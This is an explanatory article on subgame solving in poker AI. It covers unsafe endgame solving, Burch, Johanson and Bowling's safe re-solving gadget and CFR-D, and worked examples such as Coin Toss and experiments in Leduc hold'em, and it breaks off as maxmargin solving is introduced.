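# Safe and nested subgame solving in poker-playing AI

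## Why part of a poker game cannot be solved on its own

In subgame solving, a game-playing program recomputes its strategy in finer detail for the part of the game that play has reached. Chess and Go programs do something similar at every move by searching forward from the current position. This is harder in poker because each player holds cards that the other cannot see, and the right way to play one part of the game depends on what the players could have won in other parts. A program that doesn't account for this can be easier to beat after the extra computation than before it. *Time and Space* (Burch, 2017) and *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describe the methods behind DeepStack, from the University of Alberta, and Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, the first two programs to beat professionals at two-player no-limit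 Texas hold'em. Both programs recompute parts of their strategy during play, and both had to do so without creating new weaknesses.

### The game and its vocabulary

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a poker game for two players, who each receive two private cards. One player posts a forced bet called the small blind, the other posts a big blind of twice the size, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. On their turn, a player can fold and give up the pot, match the opponent's bet, or bet any amount from a minimum up to their whole remaining stack. If neither player folds, the better five-card hand wins.

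Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ decision points in the version of no-limit hold'em that programs play at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, with blinds of $50 and $100 and stacks of $20,000. In comparison, chess has around 10⁴⁷ positions. Nearly all of the game's size comes from the freedom to bet any amount. Limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, has 3.2 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and Burch and three co-authors computed a strategy for it so close to perfect that a human lifetime of play would not reveal the difference.

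A decision point in this count is an information set, the set of game states that a player cannot tell apart. On the river, a player sees seven cards, two private and five shared. The opponent could hold any of 990 hands from the remaining 45 cards, so the player's information set contains 990 states, and the player has to act the same way in all of them. Johanson's count of game states, 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴, is therefore about 990 times the count of information sets.

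A public state consists of the bets so far and the face-up cards, which everyone at the table can see. Suppose the small blind raises to $250, the big blind re-raises to $750, the small blind calls, and the flop comes jack of clubs, six of spades, two of clubs. That betting and those three cards make up a public state. A subgame is everything that can follow from a public state, with every hand either player might hold. The part of the game before the subgames is called the trunk.

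A subgame must include every hand the players could hold. Burch explains why with Kuhn poker, a toy game in which each player receives one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. Six deals are possible. A first player with the jack cannot tell whether the opponent has the queen or the king, so those two deals must be in the same subgame. A second player with the queen cannot tell whether the first has the jack or the king, which adds another deal, and the same reasoning adds the rest. Only something that both players observe can separate one subgame from another, such as the first player's choice between checking (declining to bet) and betting.

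A range is the probability of each hand a player may hold, given that player's strategy and actions so far. Betting can change a range, as another of Burch's small games shows. You hold a jack or a king with equal probability, and your opponent always holds a queen. You always bet with the king. With the jack, you can check and lose 1 chip, or bet as a bluff. If you bet, the opponent can fold and lose 1 chip, or call and play for 2. If you bluff with the jack one time in three, your range after betting is 3/4 kings and 1/4 jacks. The opponent loses 1 chip by folding. Calling loses 2 chips with probability 3/4 and wins 2 with probability 1/4, for an average loss of 1. Whichever the opponent chooses, you win 1/3 of a chip per deal on average.

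Any other bluffing frequency does worse against an opponent who knows it. If you never bluff, the opponent folds to every bet and you average zero; if you always bluff, the opponent calls every bet and you average zero again. Such a reply, the most profitable one against a known strategy, is a best response. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its owner a fixed value whatever the opponent does. Exploitability measures the shortfall: how much more a perfect opponent wins against a strategy than against an equilibrium strategy. Never bluffing, in Burch's game, has an exploitability of 1/3 of a chip. (For a pair of strategies some researchers, Burch among them, report the average over both players.)

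Poker researchers usually state winnings and exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). A player who wins 2,000 chips over 1,000 hands with a big blind of 100 wins 20 mbb/h. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 mbb/h, which is a useful comparison when a program's exploitability looks large.

A counterfactual value is what a player would expect from an information set if that player had played to reach it. For example, a player who never bluffs will never have bet with a jack, so an ordinary expected value gives that situation no weight. The situation still has a counterfactual value. Against an opponent who folds to every bet, it is +1, compared with −1 for checking, and the difference is what the player gives up by never bluffing. To compute a counterfactual value, one averages over the states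 in the information set, weighting each by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to it and leaving out the player's own earlier choices.

### From the whole game to a blueprint

Most of the programs discussed below approximate an equilibrium with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program plays against itself over many iterations. At each information set, it keeps a running total for each action, called the regret, of how much more counterfactual value that action would have earned than the strategies the program used. In the next iteration, it chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. Regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no regret is positive, the program chooses uniformly at random. It then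 computes the counterfactual values of the new strategies, updates the regrets and starts again. The average strategy over all iterations approaches an equilibrium, though the strategy from any single iteration may be poor. Zinkevich and colleagues proved a bound on the average regret per iteration that grows with the number of information sets and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of iterations.

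Standard CFR stores two numbers for every action at every information set. Johanson calculated that this would take about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory for the competition's no-limit game (a yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes), so nobody runs it on the real game. Researchers instead run CFR on an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that groups similar hands or allows only a few bet sizes. For limit hold'em, Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten groups per round according to their chances of winning, which reduced the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ to 5.73 × 10⁷. No-limit programs also have to limit the bet sizes. Johanson justifies this by arguing that a player with $20,000 gains little by treating a $99 bet and a $101 bet differently from a $100 bet.

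The solution of the abstraction becomes the program's blueprint, its strategy for the full game. In the simplest design, the program computes the blueprint once, before play. During play, it only looks up the group its hand belongs to and chooses an action according to the probabilities stored there.

It is hard to judge how good a blueprint is in the real game from how well it solves the abstraction. The largest one that Zinkevich and colleagues computed was exploitable by only 2.2 mbb/h inside its own abstract game, but an opponent in the full game can make distinctions that the abstraction lacks, and at the time nobody could compute how much an opponent could gain from them. A finer abstraction usually helps, but Burch points to cases in which a strict refinement produced a more exploitable strategy. With no-limit betting, a solver may fail to find a good strategy even for the abstract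 game. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) cites a program whose measured exploitability within its abstraction was 800 mbb/h, slightly worse than folding every hand.

The blueprint is weakest late in a hand, when there are the most distinct situations and a CFR variant that samples the game visits each one only occasionally. By the river, however, play has ruled out most of the game tree, and the program can solve the rest in seconds, in far more detail than the blueprint does.

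### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game small enough to solve by hand. A coin lands Heads or Tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 chooses Sell or Play. Selling a Heads coin earns player 1 $0.50, and selling a Tails coin loses $0.50. If player 1 chooses Play, player 2 either guesses how the coin landed or forfeits. The table gives player 1's winnings in dollars, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins.

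| Coin | Sell | Play, guess Heads | Play, guess Tails | Play, forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +0.5 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Tails | −0.5 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The relevant subgame follows Play and consists of a single decision by player 2, who does not know which of two states the game is in.

Forfeiting is never a good idea, so let player 2 guess Heads with probability q and Tails otherwise. If the coin is Heads, Play earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2q, against 0.5 for Sell. If it is Tails, Play earns 2q − 1, against −0.5 for Sell. A player 1 who knows q takes the better option each time and earns

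½ × max(0.5, 1 − 2q) + ½ × max(−0.5, 2q − 1)

per game. For every q between 0 and 1 this equals the distance between q and 1/4. Always guessing Heads (q = 1) costs player 2 $0.75 a game; always guessing Tails (q = 0) costs $0.25. Only at q = 1/4 does player 1 earn nothing, and player 2 cannot hope for better than that, since player 1 can always secure zero by selling every coin. Player 2's best play is therefore Heads a quarter of the time and Tails three quarters.

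If the two sale prices are swapped, a Tails coin sells for $0.50 and a Heads coin costs $0.50 to get rid of. By the same calculation, player 1 now earns the distance between q and 3/4, so player 2 should guess Heads three quarters of the time. A player 2 who kept to the old mixture would lose $0.50 a game. The available guesses and their payoffs in the Play subgame are the same as before. Player 2's best strategy changed because the swap changed the value of selling, an option that player 1 has already turned down by the time player 2 acts.

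This is because the sale prices affect which coins player 1 wants to play. When Heads sells well, player 1 gives up a good sale by playing it, so player 2 can guess Tails most of the time without making Play the better choice. In poker, the equivalent of Sell is every other line of betting the opponent could have taken, such as folding earlier or raising instead of calling. The strategy for a river subgame has to take all of these alternatives into account, although none of them is part of the subgame.

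Brown and Sandholm suppose an imperfect strategy to improve on, called the blueprint. In it, player 1 plays three quarters of all Heads coins and half of all Tails coins, and sells the rest. Player 2 answers Play by guessing Heads with probability 1/2, guessing Tails with probability 1/4 and forfeiting with probability 1/4. Against that reply, Play is worth 0 to player 1 with Heads (half the time −1, half the time +1) and 0.5 with Tails. A perfect opponent would sell every Heads coin for 0.5 and play every Tails coin for an expected 0.5, winning $0.50 a game on average. Since the equilibrium value is zero, player 2's blueprint has an exploitability of 0.5. Forfeiting is plainly a mistake, and changing only the subgame strategy so that player 2 guesses Tails instead would halve the loss to 0.25.

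### Unsafe solving

The most natural way to recompute the subgame is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe solving. The program uses the blueprint to calculate the opponent's range, which is the probability of each hand the opponent could hold. It then solves the rest as a separate game in which chance deals the hands with those probabilities.

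Under the Coin Toss blueprint, player 1 reaches the subgame holding Heads with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 and holding Tails with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Dividing each by their sum gives a range of 60% Heads and 40% Tails. Against that range, player 2 wins an average of $0.20 by guessing Heads, loses an average of $0.20 by guessing Tails, and loses $1 by forfeiting, so the solution is to guess Heads every time.

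Player 1 can now sell every Heads coin and play only with Tails. This earns 0.5 in half of the games and 1 in the other half, an average of 0.75. Recomputing the subgame has therefore raised player 2's exploitability from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the arithmetic was exact and no abstraction was used. The error comes from assuming that player 1 will keep to the earlier strategy, which the 60% figure is based on. Player 1 can change strategy as soon as player 2 predictably guesses Heads.

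Poker programmers split games up this way despite these problems, because they had few alternatives. *A Time and Space Efficient Algorithm* (Jackson, 2014) still called it the standard approach and traced it back to work from 2003. Burch, who co-wrote that work, later described its division of limit hold'em into nine pieces as unsound, and explained that computers had too little memory to attempt the game any other way.

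Gilpin and Sandholm, at Carnegie Mellon, ran the second computation during the hand. Their program GS1, from 2006, solved the first two betting rounds of limit hold'em in advance on the crude assumption that nobody would bet afterwards. Once play reached the turn, it updated the probability of each hand from the betting so far and solved the last two rounds. *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007) describes its successor, GS2, which solved the first three rounds in advance, with payoffs that took simulated betting on the river into account. That computation took six days and 70 gigabytes of memory. GS2 then used only the first two rounds of the result and recomputed the last two during play, grouping the hands into 10 classes on the turn and 100 on the river to finish within about a minute.

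GS2 won 38 of 50 thousand-hand matches against GS1. It statistically tied with Sparbot, the program that came out of the 2003 work, and with Vexbot, which modelled its opponents' habits. These matches provide little evidence about real-time solving itself, because GS2 had no precomputed river strategy for comparison. For a while the field turned away from splitting the game. In *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games*, Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen analysed all four rounds of limit hold'em in a single run, and their program beat both GS2 and Sparbot.

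### Endgame solving in no-limit hold'em

Researchers returned to the idea for no-limit hold'em, where even a good abstraction leaves out most of the bets. Ganzfried and Sandholm kept a blueprint for all four rounds and replaced only its river strategy with a new solution computed during play. They called this endgame solving.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's program begins with the two players' ranges. Five shared cards leave 1,081 possible hands for a player, and for each hand the program looks up how likely the blueprint would have been to bet the way each player did. It then combines the two lists into joint probabilities and removes pairs of hands that share a card, since both players cannot hold it. GS1 and GS2 had treated the two ranges as independent. A naive calculation would read the enormous strategy file once for every pair of hands, more than a million times, but Ganzfried and Sandholm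 found a way to read it only once per hand.

Next the program computes how often each hand would beat the opponent's range and groups hands with similar chances. This gives endgame solving an advantage over computation done in advance, because abstractions usually rate a hand by its chances against a random hand, and an opponent who has called large bets all the way to the river rarely holds a random hand. Finally the program picks a set of bet sizes suited to the pot and stacks, and solves the resulting small game exactly by linear programming. Endgame solving also uses the true pot, which corrects an error that builds up when the opponent bets an amount the blueprint lacks. In an example from Ganzfried and Sandholm, the program has to treat a bet of 10,000 as 5,000, so after calling it would act as if the pot held 15,000 when it held 25,000.

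In one sample hand, the program holds the eight of diamonds and the ten of hearts, the five shared cards are jack, six, two, king and queen, and the pot is $2,250. The program has no pair or better. According to the blueprint's ranges, the opponent would never have played this way with a worse hand, so the program's chance of winning a showdown is zero. After the opponent checks, the solution is to check about 74% of the time and otherwise bluff, mostly with bets between two thirds of the pot and the full pot. The computation took just under seven seconds. Both the zero chance of winning and the bluffing frequency depend on the assumption that the opponent followed the blueprint earlier in the hand.

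Ganzfried and Sandholm tested endgame solving against Hyperborean and Slumbot, the two strongest programs of the 2013 competition, by playing the same base program with and without it. Over the hands that reached the river, endgame solving added 87 mbb/h against Hyperborean and 29 against Slumbot, with 95% confidence intervals of ±50 and ±25. Only about a quarter of hands get that far, so the gain over all hands was about a quarter as large. Some of the gain may come from a difference in how the two versions chose actions on the river. The base program always took its most probable action, to compensate for imperfect convergence, while the endgame solver randomized as its solution prescribed.

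Winning more from two particular opponents does not mean a program is harder to exploit. Neither Hyperborean nor Slumbot was built to look for the weakness that Coin Toss exposes. The match results show that unsafe solving was useful in the competition as it stood in 2013, but not that it brought the program closer to equilibrium.

### When the assumed range is nearly right

Unsafe solving works well against an opponent who does not change strategy. If player 1 in Coin Toss keeps to the blueprint, player 2's old strategy loses an average of $0.20 when player 1 chooses Play, while the unsafe solution wins an average of $0.20. No other strategy for the subgame does better against that range. The range does not have to be exact. If the true share of Heads coins is 55% rather than 60%, always guessing Heads still wins an average of $0.10. Expected winnings change in proportion to the error in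 the range, so a small error makes little difference. A blueprint close to equilibrium also gives the opponent little reason to stray far from it, as long as the program's own replies stay balanced.

That last condition is difficult to meet because even a perfect range does not guarantee it. Ganzfried and Sandholm proved this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses first, in secret, and player 2 then replies. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time. If player 2's solver is given this exact range for player 1, every reply earns zero on average, so always playing rock counts as a correct solution. Player 1 can then beat it by switching to paper. The same problem occurs in Coin Toss. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses Play equally often with Heads and with Tails, so player 2 faces each half the time. Any mixture of guesses breaks even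 against that range, including the one that loses $0.75 a game once player 1 adapts.

Solving the subgame alone is unreliable in these two games because player 1 has no move left inside it. Nothing there punishes a lopsided strategy for player 2, so the solver cannot detect one. Ganzfried and Sandholm also describe the opposite arrangement, in which player 1 openly picks one of many small games and the two players then play it. Solving just the chosen game is sound in this case, because player 2 sees the choice and everything that matters happens afterwards. They state the general condition in terms of two error sizes, ε and δ. If every strategy exploitable by more than ε in the full game is also exploitable by more than δ within the subgame, then any subgame solution accurate to within δ is accurate to within ε in the full game. They concede that the result is nearly trivial, but it indicates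 that the missing alternatives outside the subgame matter less when an opponent can do more inside it to punish a bad strategy.

Poker falls somewhere in between. A player on the river can still bet, raise, call or fold, so a mistake such as bluffing far too often loses money within the subgame, and the solver will correct it. Other mistakes lose money only when the opponent reaches the subgame with different hands. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, Jackson found that solving the whole game left an exploitability of 0.49 mbb/h, while solving its subgames by the standard approach left 38.53 mbb/h. The second figure is nearly eighty times the first, though still far below the 750 mbb/h of a player who always folds.

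Ganzfried and Sandholm could not say how small ε was for full no-limit hold'em, or whether any variant of poker meets their condition well enough to guarantee low exploitability. A program that uses unsafe solving therefore assumes a range for the opponent without knowing how much it could lose if that range is wrong. In 2014 Burch, Johanson and Bowling removed the need for this assumption by adding an option to the recomputed subgame that lets the opponent stay out of it.

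## The 2014 re-solving gadget and its guarantee

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, showed how to recompute a subgame strategy without making the whole strategy more exploitable. A program short of memory could use this method to discard its subgame strategies and rebuild each one when play reached it. A program with a weak strategy could also replace part of it and be sure of doing at least as well as before against a perfect opponent. They call the method re-solving because it starts from an existing strategy.

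### What the program remembers

Unsafe solving starts from both players' ranges. Re-solving keeps the program's own range but replaces the opponent's range with the opponent's counterfactual values, one for each hand the opponent might hold. Each value is calculated for an opponent who responds perfectly to the program's existing strategy. On a hold'em river, the program keeps 1,081 probabilities and 1,081 values. It can delete everything else about the old subgame strategy.

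Burch and colleagues write the counterfactual value of an opponent's hand I as

v(I) = Σ π₋(h) u(h),

where h runs over the states in which the opponent holds that hand, π₋(h) is the probability that the cards and the program's own actions would lead to h, and u(h) is what the opponent earns from there on average. Dividing v(I) by the sum of the weights gives the ordinary average in chips.

The opponent's response has to be optimal even with hands that would never reach the subgame. If the opponent does best by folding a certain hand before the flop, an ordinary best response can include any plan for that hand on the river, because the plan is never used. A value computed from a terrible plan would be too low, and the program might find no strategy that holds the opponent to it. Burch and colleagues therefore use a counterfactual best response, which picks the most valuable action at every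 information set, even those the opponent would never reach. The standard way of computing a best response, which works backwards from the end of the game, automatically produces a counterfactual best response.

Using these values avoids the weak point of unsafe solving, which was its assumption about how the opponent has played so far. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information, still defines safe re-solving by the player's range and the opponent's counterfactual values.

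### Building the gadget game

The gadget game starts by randomly picking one of the states at the root of the subgame, which in poker means a hand for each player. State r is picked with probability π₋(r)/k, where k is the sum of π₋ over all root states. These probabilities depend on the program's earlier actions but not on the opponent's. An opponent's hand that the blueprint would have folded earlier therefore comes up as often as the cards and the program's own range allow.

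Next the opponent, who sees only their own hand, chooses to terminate or follow. Terminating ends the gadget game and gives the opponent the alternative payoff, which comes from the stored value for that hand. Following leads into the original subgame, with its actions unchanged. The opponent can bring any range into the subgame by choosing which hands to follow with. The program therefore has to prepare for every range, whereas unsafe solving prepares for only one.

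The payoffs need rescaling to match the real game. If the values of π₋ add up to 0.2, dividing by k makes every state five times as likely, so Burch and colleagues multiply every payoff in the subgame by k to compensate. For the same reason, the alternative payoff for hand I is

k v(I) / Σ π₋(h),

with the sum again over the states in which the opponent holds I. The opponent holds that hand in the gadget game with probability Σ π₋(h)/k, so always terminating with it contributes exactly v(I) to the opponent's total. Following contributes the hand's counterfactual value against the program's new strategy. The solver can then compare the two options directly.

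If the program acts first in the subgame, the opponent has no decision at the root and so, strictly speaking, no information set there. Burch and colleagues therefore group the root states by the opponent's earlier information sets and actions. In hold'em this gives one group for each private hand.

Finally, a solver such as CFR computes an equilibrium of the gadget game. The program plays its own strategy from that equilibrium in the real subgame and discards the opponent's, which includes a choice that doesn't exist in the real game. Getting new strategies for both players requires building and solving two gadget games, whereas a single unsafe solve produces both.

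### Why the new strategy is safe

The guarantee rests on a theorem about changing the program's strategy only inside the subgame. If the change does not raise the opponent's best-response value for any hand at the subgame's root, then the opponent's best response in the whole game earns no more than before, so the program is no more exploitable.

The proof, which Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) gave in an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, works backwards through the trunk from the opponent's last decision before the subgame. Each action there leads to the subgame, to some other part of the game, or to a mixture of the two that depends on the cards and on the program's trunk strategy. The values inside the subgame have not risen, and the values elsewhere are the same as before because the program has not changed its play there. No action has become more valuable to the opponent,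 so the best action is worth no more than before. The same argument applies to each earlier decision, back to the start of the game. The opponent therefore cannot gain from the program's new subgame strategy, even by changing strategy anywhere in the trunk.

A solution of the gadget game meets the theorem's condition. The opponent can terminate with every hand and collect the sum of the stored values, so in equilibrium it gets at least that sum. It also gets no more than that, because the program could go back to its old strategy, against which following never beats terminating. If the program's new strategy let any hand earn more than its stored value, the opponent could follow with that hand, terminate with the rest and get more than the sum, which is impossible against an equilibrium strategy.

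In the version of rock-paper-scissors where unsafe solving fails, the stored values are enough to recover player 2's equilibrium strategy. Player 1's equilibrium values for rock, paper and scissors are all 0. If player 2 always replied with rock, the value of paper would rise to 1, so the gadget game rules that strategy out. Suppose player 2 replies with rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Player 1 then earns s − p with rock, r − s with paper and p − r with scissors. None of these may exceed the stored value of 0, so s ≤ p ≤ r ≤ s, and all three probabilities must be 1/3.

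### The gadget game for Coin Toss

In Coin Toss, player 2 is the program and player 1 is the opponent. The blueprint's values for Play, 0 with Heads and 0.5 with Tails, become the alternative payoffs. Player 2 has taken no earlier action, so the opening chance event gives Heads and Tails equal probability, instead of the 60% and 40% used in unsafe solving. k is 1, so the payoffs need no rescaling.

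Let player 2 guess Heads with probability h and Tails with probability t, and forfeit otherwise. Player 1 wins $1 unless the guess is right, so following is worth 1 − 2h with Heads and 1 − 2t with Tails. In the gadget game, player 1 takes the better option each time and earns

½ × max(0, 1 − 2h) + ½ × max(0.5, 1 − 2t).

The lowest value player 2 can force is 0.25, and the strategies that achieve it are exactly those with h at least 1/2 and t at least 1/4. The unsafe solution, h = 1, fails because player 1 would terminate with Heads and follow with Tails, for an average of 0.5.

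The blueprint has h = 1/2 and t = 1/4, so it is itself a solution. As Brown and Sandholm point out, a program that re-solves this subgame may go on forfeiting a quarter of the time. Solutions without any forfeits do not all improve on the blueprint either. To see this, put the Sell option back. With h at least 1/2, player 1 does best to sell every Heads coin for 0.5. With t between 1/4 and 1/2, player 1 does best to play every Tails coin, which earns 1 − 2t. In the whole game player 1 therefore averages

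½ × 0.5 + ½ × (1 − 2t) = 0.75 − t.

| Player 2's strategy | Guess Heads | Guess Tails | Forfeit | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (safe) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Safe, no forfeits | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safe, least exploitable | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unsafe solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The gadget game's solutions do not include the equilibrium strategy, because it would break the theorem's condition by raising player 1's value for playing a Heads coin from 0 to 0.5. That increase would not hurt player 2, since player 1 can already sell the coin for 0.5. Requiring every value to stay at or below its old level guarantees safety but is stricter than necessary.

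### Errors in the solution and in the stored values

A solver that has only seconds to run will not reach an exact equilibrium of the gadget game. Suppose its strategy there is exploitable by ε_R. If the stored values are exact best-response values, the hands that now earn more than their stored values exceed them by at most ε_R in total, so the program's exploitability in the whole game rises by at most ε_R.

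The stored values may be inexact too. A program might have saved the values that the opponent earned in an approximate equilibrium, where the opponent could have gained up to ε_S at each information set by responding better. Burch and colleagues proved that in this case re-solving raises exploitability by at most

(N − 1) ε_S + ε_R,

where N is the number of the opponent's information sets at the root. The factor N − 1 appears because the gadget game limits the opponent's total and not the value of each hand separately. In the worst case, every hand but one comes out ε_S below what a best response to the original strategy would earn, the remaining hand gains everything that the others lost, and the opponent always brings that hand to the subgame. On a hold'em river N is 1,081, so the bound says little unless the original solution is very accurate.

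Burch later proved a version that depends on the total error. If the differences between the stored values and the true best-response values add up to ε_E over all hands, re-solving raises exploitability by at most ε_E + ε_R. The bound is therefore the same for one large error as for many small ones with the same total.

### Solving a game without storing its strategy

Re-solving starts from values that normally come from a strategy for the whole game, and that strategy may be too big to store. Burch and colleagues' second algorithm, CFR-D, computes the trunk strategy and the values without ever storing a complete strategy.

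CFR-D runs ordinary CFR in the trunk. In each iteration, the players' current trunk strategies determine both ranges at the root of every subgame. The algorithm solves each subgame in turn for those ranges, adds the resulting counterfactual values for both players to a running average, and deletes the subgame strategy to free memory. After the last subgame, it uses that iteration's values to update the regrets in the trunk. The output is an average strategy for the trunk and an average value for every hand at the root of every subgame. During play, the program follows the trunk strategy until it reaches a subgame, then builds a gadget game from the averages and re-solves.

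Each iteration's computation takes both ranges as given, as unsafe solving does. This causes no trouble in CFR-D, because the algorithm never plays the resulting strategies and the next iteration adjusts the trunk strategy to the values. Rock-paper-scissors shows how the errors cancel. In the first iteration, player 1 chooses uniformly at random and every reply is equally good, so suppose the solver picks rock. Player 1's values for rock, paper and scissors are then 0, 1 and −1, and in the second iteration player 1 always plays paper. The solver replies with scissors, which gives values of 1, −1 and 0. Player 1's total regrets are now 2, 1 and 0, so in the third iteration player 1 plays rock two thirds of the time and paper one third. The solver replies with paper, and the values are −1, 0 and 1.

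Each of the solver's three replies would be easy to beat on its own. But the three lists of values average to 0, 0 and 0, as in equilibrium, and a gadget game with those alternative payoffs gives player 2 the correct uniform strategy. Further iterations move the averages away from zero again, but by less and less.

Burch and colleagues proved that after T iterations, a player's average regret per iteration is at most

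Δ |I_TR| √(A/T) + N_S ε_S.

In the first term, Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, |I_TR| is the number of information sets in the trunk, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. This term is the usual CFR bound for the trunk alone, and it shrinks as T grows. In the second term, N_S is the number of information sets at the roots of the subgames, and ε_S is the most regret that the solver leaves at any of them in an iteration. More trunk iterations do not reduce this term, so an accurate result also requires accurate subgame solutions. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, the average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium.

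The subgame solver must also find good play for hands that never reach the subgame under the current trunk strategy, because computing the trunk strategy may require the values those hands would have there. CFR does this automatically. A solver based on linear programming may play such hands arbitrarily, but a short best-response computation can fix this.

Re-solving can greatly reduce the memory needed. Splitting a game of S states halfway to the end gives a trunk and subgames that each have on the order of √S states. For limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues put the requirement at under 16 gigabytes, compared with over 200 terabytes for a complete strategy. In Burch's thesis, which splits the game just before the turn card, the trunk takes 5.6 GiB and the values at the roots of the subgames take 2.8 GiB. Each of the 142,155 subgames takes 6.9 GiB, but only one has to be in memory at a time,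 so the total is a little over 15 GiB.

CFR-D's drawback is that it is slower than CFR. CFR needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations to bring its error below ε. CFR-D needs that many iterations in the trunk, and if it uses CFR in the subgames, it needs about as many in every subgame for each trunk iteration. The work therefore grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much work with CFR-D, compared with four times as much with CFR. Burch and colleagues conceded that this was too slow for limit hold'em on the computers of the time.

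Less than a year later, *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) solved limit hold'em with a different method. It used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, and kept the whole strategy in compressed storage. CFR+ is less useful when combined with CFR-D. Its error is usually inversely proportional to the number of iterations, but when Burch tried it in the trunk of CFR-D, the error was inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. For no-limit hold'em, a version of CFR-D that splits subgames into smaller subgames would fit in a modern computer's memory, but Burch estimated that a single iteration would take longer than a human lifetime.

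### Experiments in Leduc hold'em

Burch and colleagues tested both algorithms on Leduc hold'em, which has only 936 information sets, so they could measure exploitability exactly. They used the first betting round as the trunk. Five betting sequences complete that round without a fold, and each leads to a subgame. The figures below are in chips per hand, averaged over the two seats.

The first experiment tested re-solving as a way to save memory. Burch and colleagues computed an almost exact equilibrium, exploitable by less than 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chips, and stored the counterfactual values at the roots of the subgames. They then deleted the subgame strategies and rebuilt them from the stored values. The exploitability of the rebuilt strategy fell towards zero in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of CFR iterations spent on the gadget games, as the theory predicts.

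For comparison, the 2014 paper also rebuilt the same subgames with Ganzfried and Sandholm's unsafe method. The exploitability of that method levelled off at about 0.080 chips, even though the range it assumed for the opponent came from a near-perfect equilibrium. Neither a better blueprint nor more iterations would have removed this loss. Running times ranged from a millisecond for 100 iterations to 25 seconds for 6.4 million, and the safe method was about a tenth of a percent slower than the unsafe one.

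In a second experiment, they solved Leduc hold'em from scratch with CFR-D, using between 500 and 32,000 iterations in the trunk and between 100 and 12,800 in each subgame. They then re-solved the subgames, at 0.8 seconds each, to measure the complete strategy. With the number of trunk iterations fixed, exploitability fell as the subgame solutions improved, then levelled off because errors from the trunk and the final re-solving remained. Leduc is small enough to solve without CFR-D, so the experiment confirms that the algorithm works but gives little evidence of how practical it would be in a larger game.

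The last experiment started from a flawed strategy, as a real poker program has to. Burch and colleagues solved an abstraction of Leduc in which a player with a jack cannot tell whether the shared card is a queen or a king, and a player with a king cannot tell whether it is a jack or a queen. Players in this abstraction still know exactly how often their hand beats a random one, but they lose information about what the opponent is likely to hold. For example, a player with a jack who sees a queen on the table should think the opponent less likely to have a queen, which affects how often a bluff will work. The abstract strategy was exploitable by 0.382 chips in the full game.

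Burch and colleagues kept the original strategy's trunk and re-solved the subgames without the abstraction. Safe re-solving lowered exploitability from 0.382 chips to 0.33 after only 200 iterations, and to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000, a reduction of 24% to 40%. Unsafe re-solving settled at 0.39, slightly worse than the original strategy. They attribute the closeness of those two figures to coincidence and warn that unsafe re-solving could do better or much worse in other situations.

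Against the original abstract strategy, which plays the trunk exactly as the unsafe solver assumes, the unsafe method won 0.032 chips per hand and the safe method won 0.028. Burch also tested both methods against an opponent that plays a best response to the original strategy, and so behaves differently in the trunk. There the safe method did better by about 0.2 chips per hand, about fifty times its 0.004 deficit against the first opponent. This is a strong case for safe re-solving when a program does not know its opponent, although the size of the advantage comes from one abstraction of one very small game.

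The safe strategy's exploitability kept varying between 0.23 and 0.29, however long the solver ran. Once none of the opponent's hands earns more than its alternative payoff, the opponent can terminate in the gadget game, so the program gains nothing by lowering the values further. As in Coin Toss, strategies that differ widely in exploitability are then equally good solutions to the gadget game, and nothing steers the solver toward the less exploitable ones.

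## Choosing among safe solutions

A safe subgame strategy may be no better than the blueprint, because the 2014 guarantee requires only that it be no more exploitable. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) still states the guarantee in much the same form.

*Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker* (Ha, 2016) expresses the gadget game as a linear program, the problem of maximizing a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The constraints require that no opponent hand earns more than its alternative payoff. The expression to maximize is the constant 0, so any strategy that meets the constraints is a solution, including the blueprint.

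### Maxmargin solving

Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, gave the solver something to maximize. For each hand I that the opponent might hold, they compare the opponent's best value against the blueprint with the best value against the new subgame strategy:

M(I) = v_old(I) − v_new(I).

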